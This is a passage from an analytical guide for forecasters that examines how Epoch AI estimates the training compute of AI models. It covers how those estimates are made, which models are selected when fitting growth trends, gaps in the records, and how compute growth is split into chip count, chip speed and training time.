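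| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None | Likely base model and Google's resources | Speculative |
| o3 (OpenAI) | None | Likely base model and OpenAI's resources | Speculative |

Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on a hint that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars." Some estimates also depend on estimates for other models. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, so any error in the GPT-4 estimate carries over. That calculation gave 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which Epoch AI raised to 1.0 × 10^25 because the older Inflection-2 had used that much and performed worse.

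The listed figure for GPT-4.5, a benchmark-based estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is especially doubtful. In a separate estimate of the model's cost, Epoch AI put the training hardware at 40,000–100,000 H100 chips running for 90–165 days. With the geometric midpoints of those ranges, 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 30–50%, the hardware method gives 2.0–3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or three to five times the benchmark estimate. Even the smallest cluster, the shortest run and the lowest utilisation give 9.2 × 10^25. The hardware figure is probably nearer the truth, because Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP. A forecaster who used the listed figure would think that GPT-4.5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4, when the true ratio may be over ten.

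The estimate for Grok 4, the usual starting point for forecasts, is based on hardware. Epoch AI calculates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok-3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At 16-bit speed and the usual utilisation, those hours give 2.6–4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the published figure of about 5 × 10^26 would require 57% utilisation. The gap may exist because part of the training used faster 8-bit numbers, or because the two estimates rest on slightly different inputs. It is less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the disagreement elsewhere. Transformer found claims, which it considered dubious, that xAI might have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, as well as other estimates closer to 10^26.

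Forecasters have less to check for 2026, because in September Epoch AI still knew of no training run larger than Grok 4's. Larger figures for 2026 models come from outside estimates of how many chips the companies could have used. A forecaster who relies on one of these figures should treat it as Speculative, even if its author labels it differently.

### What the figure includes

Even a perfectly accurate record gives only the number of operations used to train the released model. Epoch AI does not adjust this count for number format, and for some older models it includes integer operations instead of floating-point ones.

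The compute figure includes the training of any base model that the developer built on. If a university fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B for a few thousand dollars, the new model's figure includes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used. This is useful for estimating what it takes to produce such a model from scratch, but adding up the compute of many models will count Meta's training run repeatedly. The training time field leaves out the base model's training. Compute calculated from the chips and hours in a fine-tuned model's record will therefore be much lower than the recorded compute, even though both entries are correct.

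The documentation is less clear about fine-tuning. One page defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, while another says that fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Adding the two columns could count the same operations twice, so a forecaster should first read the notes for the models that matter to the forecast. The difference is negligible for the largest older models.

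The figure excludes experiments, failed runs, models that the company never released, and the compute needed to serve the model to users.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scored results, is now a large part of post-training, the stage after pre-training. It makes both of the direct methods harder to apply. The model first generates an answer, which costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and then trains on it, which costs another 6. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) accordingly uses this formula:

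reinforcement learning compute ≈ 8 × parameters × tokens

Using the usual factor of 6 would leave out a quarter of the compute. The number of tokens is also harder to find out, because the model generates them during training and few developers report the total.

A hardware estimate, by contrast, is likely to be too high, because reinforcement learning involves generating text, which chips do much less efficiently than processing existing text. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, and its appendix has an even lower range, 1–10%. If a developer spends half its chip time on pre-training at 40% utilisation and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, the average is 25%, so an estimator who applies 40% to the whole run will get a figure 1.6 times too high.

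Until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, leaving post-training out of a compute estimate made a difference of only about 1%, because developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training, according to Epoch AI. Since then, by one estimate Epoch AI cites, developers have been able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Epoch AI does not expect such growth to last much longer than a year, but an estimate that covers only pre-training could now miss half the total.

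Developers do not agree on what to count, either. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, compares several models by training compute but leaves reinforcement learning out of the figure for its own model. It takes the other models' figures from public reports and warns that they cover different stages of training. *Thomson* (2026) uses the hardware method from the European Union's guidelines and includes 32 extra chips that only scored the model's answers. A trend line through both kinds of figures would partly reflect changes in what developers count. The March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data has a separate column for post-training compute, and a forecaster should check whether that column is filled in before assuming that a model's total includes post-training.

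Synthetic data, which is text that another model generates for training, raises a harder problem. If a large model with a trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and a developer trains a model a tenth of its size on them, generating the data takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^24. The usual figure for the smaller model would leave out more than three quarters of this compute, even before counting the large model's own training. Epoch AI says that how to treat the larger model's training is an open question. Its file of frontier models has a column for compute used for synthetic data and distillation (training a model on another's outputs), so a user can at least add this when Epoch AI has an estimate.

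Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that if regulators don't count teacher models, a company can stay under a compute threshold by training a big model and distilling it into a smaller one. They note that the European Commission's draft guidelines count teacher models and data preparation, while those of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, let developers leave the teacher out. Casper and colleagues would count everything that goes into developing the final system, except free public resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

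Their proposal closes the loophole but would be hard to apply to a public dataset. Their example of hidden costs is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the training of R1, which was used to help train it. But R1 was itself a further-trained version of V3. An accountant could reasonably assign the shared compute to either model, and outsiders would seldom know enough to divide it. For forecasting, applying the same rule every year matters more than counting all the compute.

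### One training run and a company's whole budget

The usual figure covers only the final training run, which was a small part of OpenAI's compute spending in the case of GPT-4.5, its largest model. Epoch AI estimated the cluster size and the duration of the run, and assumed that OpenAI paid $1.50–3 per hour for each H100 chip. The geometric midpoints give a cost of about $400 million for the final run. That is about 6% of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development and $1.8 billion to serving users.

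The total is itself uncertain, because it comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over, and because Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread $1 billion of research costs across several years. But even if OpenAI spent only $5 billion altogether, the run would account for just 8% of that.

The pattern does not seem limited to OpenAI. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Experiments leave chips idle more often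 than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

A forecaster who starts from company budgets has to allow for this gap. Assuming that half of OpenAI's 2024 budget went into one run would have given a cost of $3.5 billion, almost nine times the estimate for GPT-4.5. The share spent on the largest run can also change. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the largest run took 6% of that, it would cost $3 billion, but there is no good evidence yet that the 6% share still applies.

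A company can increase its total research effort while using less compute to train its flagship model. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Someone who looked only at the flagship models would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling down.

### Why imputed estimates are circular

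Forecasters often want to know how performance depends on compute so that they can turn a projection of FLOP into a projection of what AI will be able to do. Imputed estimates are useless for finding that relationship because Epoch AI produced them by assuming how scores depend on compute. Plotting the scores against the imputed compute will reproduce the assumed curve, and the extra points will make the relationship look tighter than it is.

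DeepSeek-V2 reached its scores with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, while the curve implied 4.6 × 10^24. Because DeepSeek published the details, the gap is visible and counts as evidence of better methods. If the company had kept them secret, the record might have contained the higher figure, and a real gain in efficiency would have looked like additional compute.

Studies of algorithmic progress are especially vulnerable when training compute is imputed from benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a check that finds the first model to reach a given capability level, then looks for later models that match it with less compute. If both models' compute is imputed from the same curve, equal scores produce equal estimates, so comparing them would show no progress even if the later model used less compute.

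Epoch AI advises users to exclude imputed estimates from any analysis of benchmarks and compute, which they can do by filtering on its field for the estimation method. A record can list several methods, so the filter should remove every record that lists benchmark scores, even alongside another method. For example, the estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra combines hardware details with benchmark scores. The filter will still miss some estimates that depend on benchmarks indirectly. Epoch AI reasoned about the size of Claude Opus 4 partly from its range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose estimate came from benchmarks.

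Filtering also changes the sample, because it removes mainly closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and keeps the open ones, whose developers may use different methods. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, used Epoch AI's figures to analyze compute and capability, and 27 of its 62 systems are closed. Anyone doing similar work should report how many closed models remain after filtering. If only a few do, the fitted relationship mostly describes open models, and applying it to closed frontier models requires assuming that it holds for them too.

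Despite the circularity, forecasters can use imputed figures to estimate how fast compute has grown, because that calculation doesn't involve benchmark scores directly. But these figures can bias the result. If methods improve while the curve stays fixed, newer models will seem to have used more and more compute even when their developers used the same amount. Forecasters should therefore calculate the growth rate with and without the imputed figures, and be wary of any growth that appears only with them.

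## Check which models the growth rate is based on

Even with accurate compute estimates, the growth rate varies widely depending on which models the forecaster fits the trend line to. Epoch AI showed this in May 2024 by applying several selection rules to one copy of its database. The data have changed since, so those rates are historical, but the reasons they differ apply to any new trend.

For each rule, Epoch AI plotted the logarithm of training compute against release date and fitted a line. The slope gives the yearly growth factor:

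| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1-fold | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at release | From 2010 | 5.3-fold | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | From 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6–4.9 |
| Ten largest, with both AlphaGo systems | From 2018 | 3.3-fold | 2.8–4.1 |
| All notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5-fold | 7.4–12.2 |
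| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1–7.3 |

A hundredfold increase takes 2.0 years at the fastest of these rates and 3.9 years at the slowest.

The intervals don't account for the disagreement between growth rates based on different selections of models. Epoch AI calculated them by bootstrapping, which meant drawing random samples from the selected models, refitting the line to each sample and looking at how much the slope varied. This measures how far chance could move the slope under one selection rule, but not whether that rule suits the forecast. The interval for all notable models ends at 4.6 and the interval for the ten largest starts at 4.9, so they don't overlap. Intervals are much wider for short periods. For notable models released after February 2022, growth was 4.4-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

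### Why the rates differ

A model can be notable without being large. PeptideBERT, a biology model from August 2023, is on the notable list even though it was trained with 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP, about 400 million times less than GPT-4. The trend for all notable models therefore covers models of very different sizes, while the trend for the ten largest covers only the biggest training runs of each period.

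The ten largest models grew faster over the whole period because of their faster growth before about 2018. Since then, they have grown at nearly the same rate as notable models overall, 4.2-fold compared with 4.1-fold. The 5.3-fold rate averages a fast early period and a slower recent one, so a forecaster who extends it from today's largest model assumes that the early pace will return.

Language models have the highest growth rate because they started with far less compute than the rest of the field. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in June 2018, used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/480 of what the image model ResNeXt-101 had used a month earlier. Two years later, GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than any model before it and 17,000 times more than the first GPT. Language models could only catch up once, so the 9.5-fold rate is a poor guide to later growth.

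Restricting the data to the largest language models does not fix this. A single line through the ten largest since 2017 gives growth of 10.0-fold a year, slightly more than for all notable language models. The rate falls to 5.0-fold only if the line's slope is allowed to change, and then only after about June 2020, soon after GPT-3. If the line can also jump at that point, the later rate is 6.7-fold, with an interval from 3.5 to 9.3. The fits with and without the jump are almost equally good. Epoch AI preferred 5-fold as its summary figure but accepted that the evidence was consistent with growth of up to 7-fold a year.

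Growth rates for individual companies were similar but had wider intervals: 5.3-fold for OpenAI's top models, 4.9-fold for Google DeepMind's and 7.1-fold for Meta's. The rate for OpenAI's flagship GPT models was 10.9-fold, but the interval ran from 4.0 to 62.6 because there were only five models. A forecaster who draws a line through GPT-1 through GPT-4, as many popular charts do, is using about the noisiest sample available.

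### What makes a model notable

In the May 2024 analysis, a model was notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, improved the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, had historical importance or had many users. Epoch AI has since raised the citation threshold to 5,000 in its documentation, though the introduction to the dataset still gives 1,000. Under the updated documentation, a model also qualifies if its training cost more than both $1 million in 2023 dollars and 1% of the training cost of the most expensive model so far. Staff can also add models they judge equally notable.

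The cost criterion matters most for a growth rate because it selects models partly by their training compute, which is what the trend is supposed to measure. Few models cost $1 million to train in the early 2010s, so the criterion mainly adds large recent models, which make growth look faster. Nobody has published the size of this effect, but a forecaster can find it by refitting the trend without the models that qualify on cost alone. The database lists the criteria that each notable model meets, so a single filter can remove them.

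A model from last year has also had far less time to collect 5,000 citations than one from 2015, so it usually has to qualify through cost, users or benchmark results, all of which favour large companies. Epoch AI tries to add prominent releases within days but may take months to add lesser ones, so the newest part of any copy of the data contains too few small models. Until those are added, the trend for all notable models is likely to look too steep at the end.

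Coverage has changed over time too. Epoch AI considers its search most thorough for language and vision models since 2018. In June 2026, it had 1,801 language and 536 vision records for that period, compared with 131 and 152 for 2010–2018. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers to record the version that used the most compute, so even a complete list would not describe the typical model.

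### What makes a model "frontier"

The definition of a frontier model has changed more than once. In their 2022 paper, Sevilla and colleagues called a model large-scale if the logarithm of its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time. They chose this threshold to match the large models they had already picked out by eye.

That rule's weakness is that small models affect which large ones qualify. Adding a batch of small academic models lowers the average, so a mid-sized model can become "large-scale" even though its own record hasn't changed. In 2024 Epoch AI switched to the running top ten, which includes only models that were among the ten largest to date when they came out, so adding small models doesn't change the list.

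On the 2024 data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year since 2010, and the new one gives 5.3-fold. Over five years, the higher rate leads to six times as much compute as the lower one. A reader who compares a "frontier" growth rate from 2022 with one from 2024 could easily mistake the change in definition for faster growth.

Epoch AI now uses two cut-offs for frontier models. It defines them as the top ten at release in the overview of its documentation, but as the top five in its guide to the data fields, and it flags 138 models as frontier on the top-five basis. The fivefold growth on its dashboard and its analysis of the longest training runs also cover top-five models. Its changelog contains no explanation for the two cut-offs.

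This inconsistency probably has little effect on growth rates, since the top five and the top ten both grew 5.3-fold a year in the 2024 analysis. It matters more for levels of compute. In an Epoch AI table of notable models with data up to September 2025, the fifth-largest model was trained with 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the tenth-largest with 3.0 × 10^25. Someone who forecasts when a "frontier" model will cost a certain amount needs to know whether the word refers to the top five or the top ten.

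### The slowdown around 2018

An outside analyst had already found a slowdown in the same database. In *Scaling AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with a bend fitted these models far better than a straight line. The two fits differed by 32 on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A difference of 5 to 10 is usually considered strong evidence.

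Epoch AI's description of this test could mislead anyone who tries to repeat it. Epoch AI says in a footnote that Lohn used models "within 10%" of the previous record. Most readers would take this to mean at least 90% of the record, which would leave very few models.

Epoch AI found a similar slowdown with its top-ten rule, whether or not it included the AlphaGo systems. It dated the slowdown to around 2018, though any date from late 2016 to mid-2019 was plausible. A line with a break outperformed a single straight line in all 1,000 random samples. The slowdown in the recorded data is therefore about as well established as anything in this analysis.

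The cause of the slowdown is much less certain. Lohn argued that larger models were bringing diminishing returns and that the expense was making companies reluctant to spend more. Epoch AI suggested that researchers in the early 2010s had been using far less compute than was available, so training compute could grow quickly until it reached about 10^22 FLOP, when further growth required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI did not have much confidence in this explanation, but it fits later events better. Lohn used data from November 2023, when GPT-4 was the largest recorded model. Less than two years later, Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4.

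The causes matter because they lead to different forecasts. If growth settled at about fourfold a year once the easy gains ran out, it could continue at that rate for some time. If companies were already becoming less willing to do larger runs, growth should have kept slowing.

### Two game-playing systems

In 2024, the estimate of recent growth in training compute depended heavily on whether it included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems from October 2017. Epoch AI estimated at the time that they were the first models above 10^23 FLOP, with over ten times the compute of any earlier model. It left them out of its preferred trend because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which made them unlike other models of the time.

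Including the two AlphaGo systems hardly affects the growth rate over the full period since 2010, which rounds to 5.3 for the ten largest models either way. But if the trend line bends in 2018, the two systems lie just before the bend and pull the line up there. The later part of the line then starts too high and has to rise more slowly to reach the models of 2024, so the recent rate falls from 4.2 to 3.3. If the line can also jump at the bend, the later part no longer has to start where the earlier part ended, and the recent rate with AlphaGo included is 4.4.

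Lohn's rule is even more sensitive to outliers because every new record raises the threshold for later models. Once the record passed 10^23 FLOP, a model needed at least 10^22 FLOP to qualify. In Epoch AI's later figures, no notable model reached 10^22 FLOP between October 2017 and September 2019.

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, had drawn a stronger conclusion from similar data. He found that the compute of the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. According to Sevilla and colleagues, this finding depended on comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, which used only a third less compute. They advised against fitting trends to record-setting models because a few outliers are likely to dominate such trends.

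The argument over AlphaGo matters much less now that Epoch AI has lowered its estimates. The table with data to September 2025 gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Master, at least 150 times less than before. The change is not in the changelog, but the new figures may leave out the simulated games. With these values, AlphaGo Zero was the fifth-largest model when it appeared and AlphaGo Master the tenth, so neither stands out. The largest run before 2018 is now GNMT, Google's translation system from 2016. GPT-3 used 47 times as much compute as GNMT, so most of the apparent stall disappears.

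A forecaster should therefore look up both records before deciding how to handle them. Including both records should make little difference if the forecaster uses the new figures.

### Models with no compute figure

A model without a compute estimate cannot affect the trend, however important it is. In November 2026, Epoch AI had training compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. That percentage is a poor measure of the problem because it counts small academic models, whose missing estimates don't affect a frontier trend. The size of the problem depends on how many of the largest models lack estimates, and the most secretive companies train many of those models.

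Many of Grok 4's competitors have no compute estimate. In its mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI had no estimate for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 or for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. OpenAI released two small open models and GPT-5 in August 2025, but the table with data to September 2025 includes only the small models. It also lacks Claude Opus 4, which had a speculative estimate on the earlier list. Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, so it cannot have had a higher estimate for any model released in the year before.

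The missing models may be the biggest ones, which would make true growth faster than recorded growth. In the table, a new model in the summer of 2025 could enter the top five with little more than 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which Google had already used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released new flagship models in the meantime. If several of them used more than this, some models in the recorded top five do not belong there, and the end of the trend line is too low.

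But secrecy can also make growth look too fast. Transformer describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4. If such models belong in the top ten but lie below the trend line, leaving them out removes low points from the end of the line and makes it steeper. The models that remain may also be unusual. Epoch AI could estimate the training compute of Grok 3 and Grok 4 partly because xAI and Elon Musk discussed their hardware publicly, and a company has more reason to do that when its cluster is exceptionally large.

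Secrecy distorts the estimated growth rate only if it changes over time. If the recorded compute of frontier models had always been half the true amount, every point would be too low by the same factor and the slope would still be right. But companies have become more secretive, so the recent part of the trend line is less reliable than the rest.

Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute of the largest training run grew 4.2-fold a year. The rate up to June 2026 is 3.4-fold if nobody had trained a larger model by then, and 4.0-fold if the largest run had reached 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, as the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates. The recorded data are consistent with both, so the gap between the two rates gives a rough idea of the size of the problem.

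### Filling gaps before fitting

One remedy is to estimate the missing values before fitting the line. Epoch AI did this in an analysis of Chinese and non-Chinese language models, based on a copy of the database from January 2025. Eleven important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no compute figure in the dataset, so Epoch AI imputed them from benchmark scores. It then followed these steps:

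1. It removed AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and models that someone had fine-tuned separately from an existing model, whose compute would otherwise count twice.
2. It took the running top ten in China and the running top ten elsewhere.
3. From those, it kept the language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

The order of the last two steps matters because selecting the ten largest language models first would have included the small ones from before 2020, and with them the rapid catch-up that produced the 9.5-fold rate. Epoch AI avoided this by first requiring each model to be near the overall frontier.

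The preferred fit gave yearly growth of 4.8-fold outside China and 2.9-fold in China since late 2021. Adding the eleven imputed models did not noticeably change either result. This is reassuring about the gaps in the data at the time, but less so about the present ones. Imputation assumes that a model's benchmark scores relate to its compute in the usual way, so it tends to place missing models close to the existing trend. The method also does not suit reasoning models, which make up most of the models missing now.

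A forecaster can still test how much the gaps matter by fitting the trend twice, once with low compute estimates for the missing models and once with high ones. For Claude Opus 4, for example, Epoch AI previously suggested a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the two growth rates are close, the missing data are not a serious problem. If the rates are far apart, the forecast should show both.

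The same analysis shows how much the choice of line matters when the data stay fixed. Outside China, growth was 4.3-fold a year if Epoch AI took the line with the lowest BIC, 4.4-fold if it allowed shorter segments, and 4.2-fold if it used only the largest model at each point. In China, choosing the line by BIC alone raised the rate from 2.9-fold to 3.5-fold a year. Chinese models would take about two years to reach the January 2025 level of the non-Chinese trend at the lower rate, and a year and a half at the higher rate.

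### How far "4–5x a year" answers the worry

Epoch AI knew that its results depended on these choices. It recommended 4–5-fold yearly growth as a summary for notable and frontier models, and as a starting point for forecasts before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. It argued that several methods give about the same range, and that the rate for frontier models hardly depends on how many models count as frontier. Growth since 2010 was between 5.2-fold and 5.4-fold a year for every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20.

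The cut-off test shows that the choice between the top five and the top ten models matters little. But the test fitted a single straight line from 2010 to 2024, and Epoch AI found that a line with a break fitted better for every cut-off. The rate that stays stable across cut-offs is therefore the long-run average, which is above the recommended range. Epoch AI did not publish each cut-off's growth rate after 2018, which is the rate a forecaster would extend. The lists also overlap, since the top 20 contains the whole top 5, and a large model with no compute estimate is missing from all of them.

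Epoch AI also checked whether growth of 4–5-fold a year, starting from GPT-3, could reproduce the training compute of the largest models of 2023. This growth gives 1–3 × 10^25 FLOP at GPT-4's release date and 4–8 × 10^25 at Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models were 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. But the data used to estimate the trend included both models, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears.

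A fairer test uses only data from before GPT-3's release. Training compute had by then grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Extending the slower rate to December 2023 gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and extending the faster rate gives about 3 × 10^26. The estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra falls between the two, but the higher figure is 15 times the lower, so the choice of models would have mattered a great deal to a forecast made in 2020.

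Later data fit the recommendation of 4–5-fold growth a year better. Grok 4 used ten times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra and came out 19 months later, which implies growth of 4.3-fold a year. The non-Chinese growth rates in the January 2025 data, between 4.2-fold and 4.8-fold a year, also fall inside this range. For forecasts of the largest training runs, 4–5-fold a year is therefore a sensible central assumption for growth up to mid-2025.

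The growth rate is a much weaker guide to recent training runs than to earlier ones, because the table to September 2025 lists only three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Two of them come from the same company. A forecast that starts in late 2026 has to extend the trend across more than a year in which Epoch AI has recorded no larger run, so it should allow for growth below 4 times a year as well as above 5.

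## Check how compute growth is split into factors

Whether training compute keeps growing at its past rate depends on what produced that growth. Forecasters therefore split the growth into factors such as the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the training time. Each factor has its own limit, so a forecaster can project slower growth for one factor once it reaches its limit and let the others continue.

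The number of chips, for example, depends on how fast companies can build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre that holds hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. A trillion-dollar cluster, which the trend would produce around 2030, would then arrive around 2035. Companies could delay this slowdown in their largest training runs for another year or two if they gave those runs a larger share of their chips.

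### Three factors since 2018

Epoch AI split the growth of frontier models since 2018, using the ten largest at release. It fitted a line to the logarithm of each factor against release date, then repeated the fits on 500 random samples of the models:

| Quantity | Median yearly growth | 10th–90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 |
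| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 |
| Product of the three, for models with all three | 4.27-fold | 3.58–4.93 |
| Recorded training compute | 4.17-fold | 3.74–4.62 |

The first three medians multiply to only 3.65 because each factor is missing for different models. For example, a model with a known number of chips but no known training time affects the line for chips but not the line for training time. When Epoch AI kept only the models with all three values and multiplied them before fitting, it got 4.27, which does not differ significantly from 4.17.

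Over five years, 4.17-fold annual growth gives nearly twice as much compute as 3.65-fold growth. A forecaster who multiplies the three published rates will get a growth rate below the trend those rates are supposed to explain.

Because the factors multiply, Epoch AI compares their contributions using logarithms. The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, training time for 33% and chip speed for 27%. These shares add up to 100% only because Epoch AI divides each contribution by the sum of the three. If the contributions are divided by the growth in recorded compute instead, training time accounts for 30%, and the three factors together leave 9% of the growth unexplained.

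The split changes somewhat with the choice of models and years. Among the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the estimated growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year.

Epoch AI left out utilisation because only 22 of the models had a value for it. Among those, it rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2). Including it would raise the product of the medians from 3.65 to 4.0, but missing records still explain the gap better, since the models with all three values reach 4.27 without it. Utilisation also can't keep growing at this rate, because from 40% it would reach its limit of 100% in less than ten years.

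Shorter number formats are another source of growth that can run out. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the speed of the leading company-owned clusters grew 2.7-fold a year in 16-bit operations, but 3.0-fold when they counted whichever common format was fastest. The switch to shorter formats therefore contributed a factor of about 1.1 a year. An H100 chip performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but developers can halve the length of their numbers only a few more times. Before extending a trend in chip speed, a forecaster should check whether it includes this gain.

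### Few records contain the factors

Epoch AI gives training compute for 38% of the models it lists, but the number of chips for only 23%, training time for 15% and utilisation for 2%. A forecaster who splits compute growth into these factors therefore has less data on each factor than on training compute itself.

Coverage is better for the largest models, but still poor. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a draft web page, only 19 of 42 frontier language models since 2020 had both a compute estimate and a training time. The values are probably not missing at random. If the most secretive companies lengthened their training runs more slowly than the open ones, for example, the measured growth in training time would be higher than the true growth across all frontier models.

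### Why the factors may not check the total

The close match between 4.27 and 4.17 is weaker evidence than it appears. Where Epoch AI used the hardware method, it calculated compute from these same factors, so multiplying them again will give roughly the recorded compute.

Suppose an estimator mistakenly records 100 days of training for a model that trained for 50. Any compute figure calculated from that training time will also be twice the true value. The factors still multiply to the recorded total, so comparing their product with that total cannot reveal the mistake. If such errors become more common over time, they raise the estimated growth rates of both training time and compute.

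Other errors affect only how compute growth is split into factors. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 starts from 246 million H100-hours, which could mean 100,000 chips running for 103 days or 200,000 running for 51. Both give the same training compute, but the shorter run would leave more room for future runs to get longer.

Researchers can also use compute to estimate one of the factors. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates training times from compute for models in Epoch AI's data, assuming that chips ran at around 27% of peak performance on average. Assuming better performance shortened the times by 16.5% on average, and assuming worse performance lengthened them by 10.2%. These times are useful for estimating environmental damage, but they cannot confirm the compute figures used to calculate them.

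Pilz and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared clusters with training runs. They estimated the speed each of the largest runs required by dividing its compute by its training time and assuming 40% utilisation. They filled in missing training times from a trend line. The required speed grew 3.4-fold a year and the speed of the leading company clusters grew 3.0-fold, a difference that was not statistically significant. The cluster data add some new information, but the 3.4-fold figure still depends on Epoch AI's compute estimates.

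A better test uses models whose compute Epoch AI estimated by counting operations, because those estimates don't depend on hardware or training time. If the factors for these models also multiply to about the recorded growth, after allowing for utilisation, the agreement supports the recorded figure. A forecaster can select these models using the dataset's field for estimation method, though few frontier models will have all the necessary values.

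### What happens if runs stop getting longer

Training time is the easiest factor to remove from a forecast. Dividing the 4.17-fold annual growth in compute by the 1.53-fold growth in training time leaves about 2.7-fold a year, which raises the time needed for a hundredfold increase in compute from 3.2 years to 4.6. Multiplying only the growth in chip speed and number of chips gives 2.4-fold a year, or 5.3 years for a hundredfold increase. The two results differ because of the same missing records that make the product of all three factors 3.65 rather than 4.17.

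The draft Epoch AI page used a more direct method. For each model with known compute and training time, Epoch AI divided compute by training time and multiplied by one year, which treats every run as equally long. This lowered estimated compute growth from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The 90% interval for the lower rate is 2.3-fold to 4.3-fold, so data from the 19 models don't show whether the slowdown would be mild or severe.

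The size of the slowdown depends on how quickly runs have been getting longer, and the estimates vary. For language models among the five largest at release, Epoch AI found growth in training time of 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, used an Epoch AI figure of 1.2-fold for notable models. In its forecast of model counts, Epoch AI projected initial growth of 1.13-fold for the largest run, between a low case with no growth and a high case of 1.31-fold. Applying each rate to the fivefold growth on Epoch AI's dashboard shows how much the choice matters:

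| Estimate of training time | Yearly growth | Compute growth without it | Wait for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models since 2018 | 1.53-fold | 3.3-fold | 3.9 years |
| Five largest language models since 2020 | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 3.6 years |
| Notable models | 1.2-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.2 years |
| Projection for the largest run | 1.13-fold | 4.4-fold | 3.1 years |

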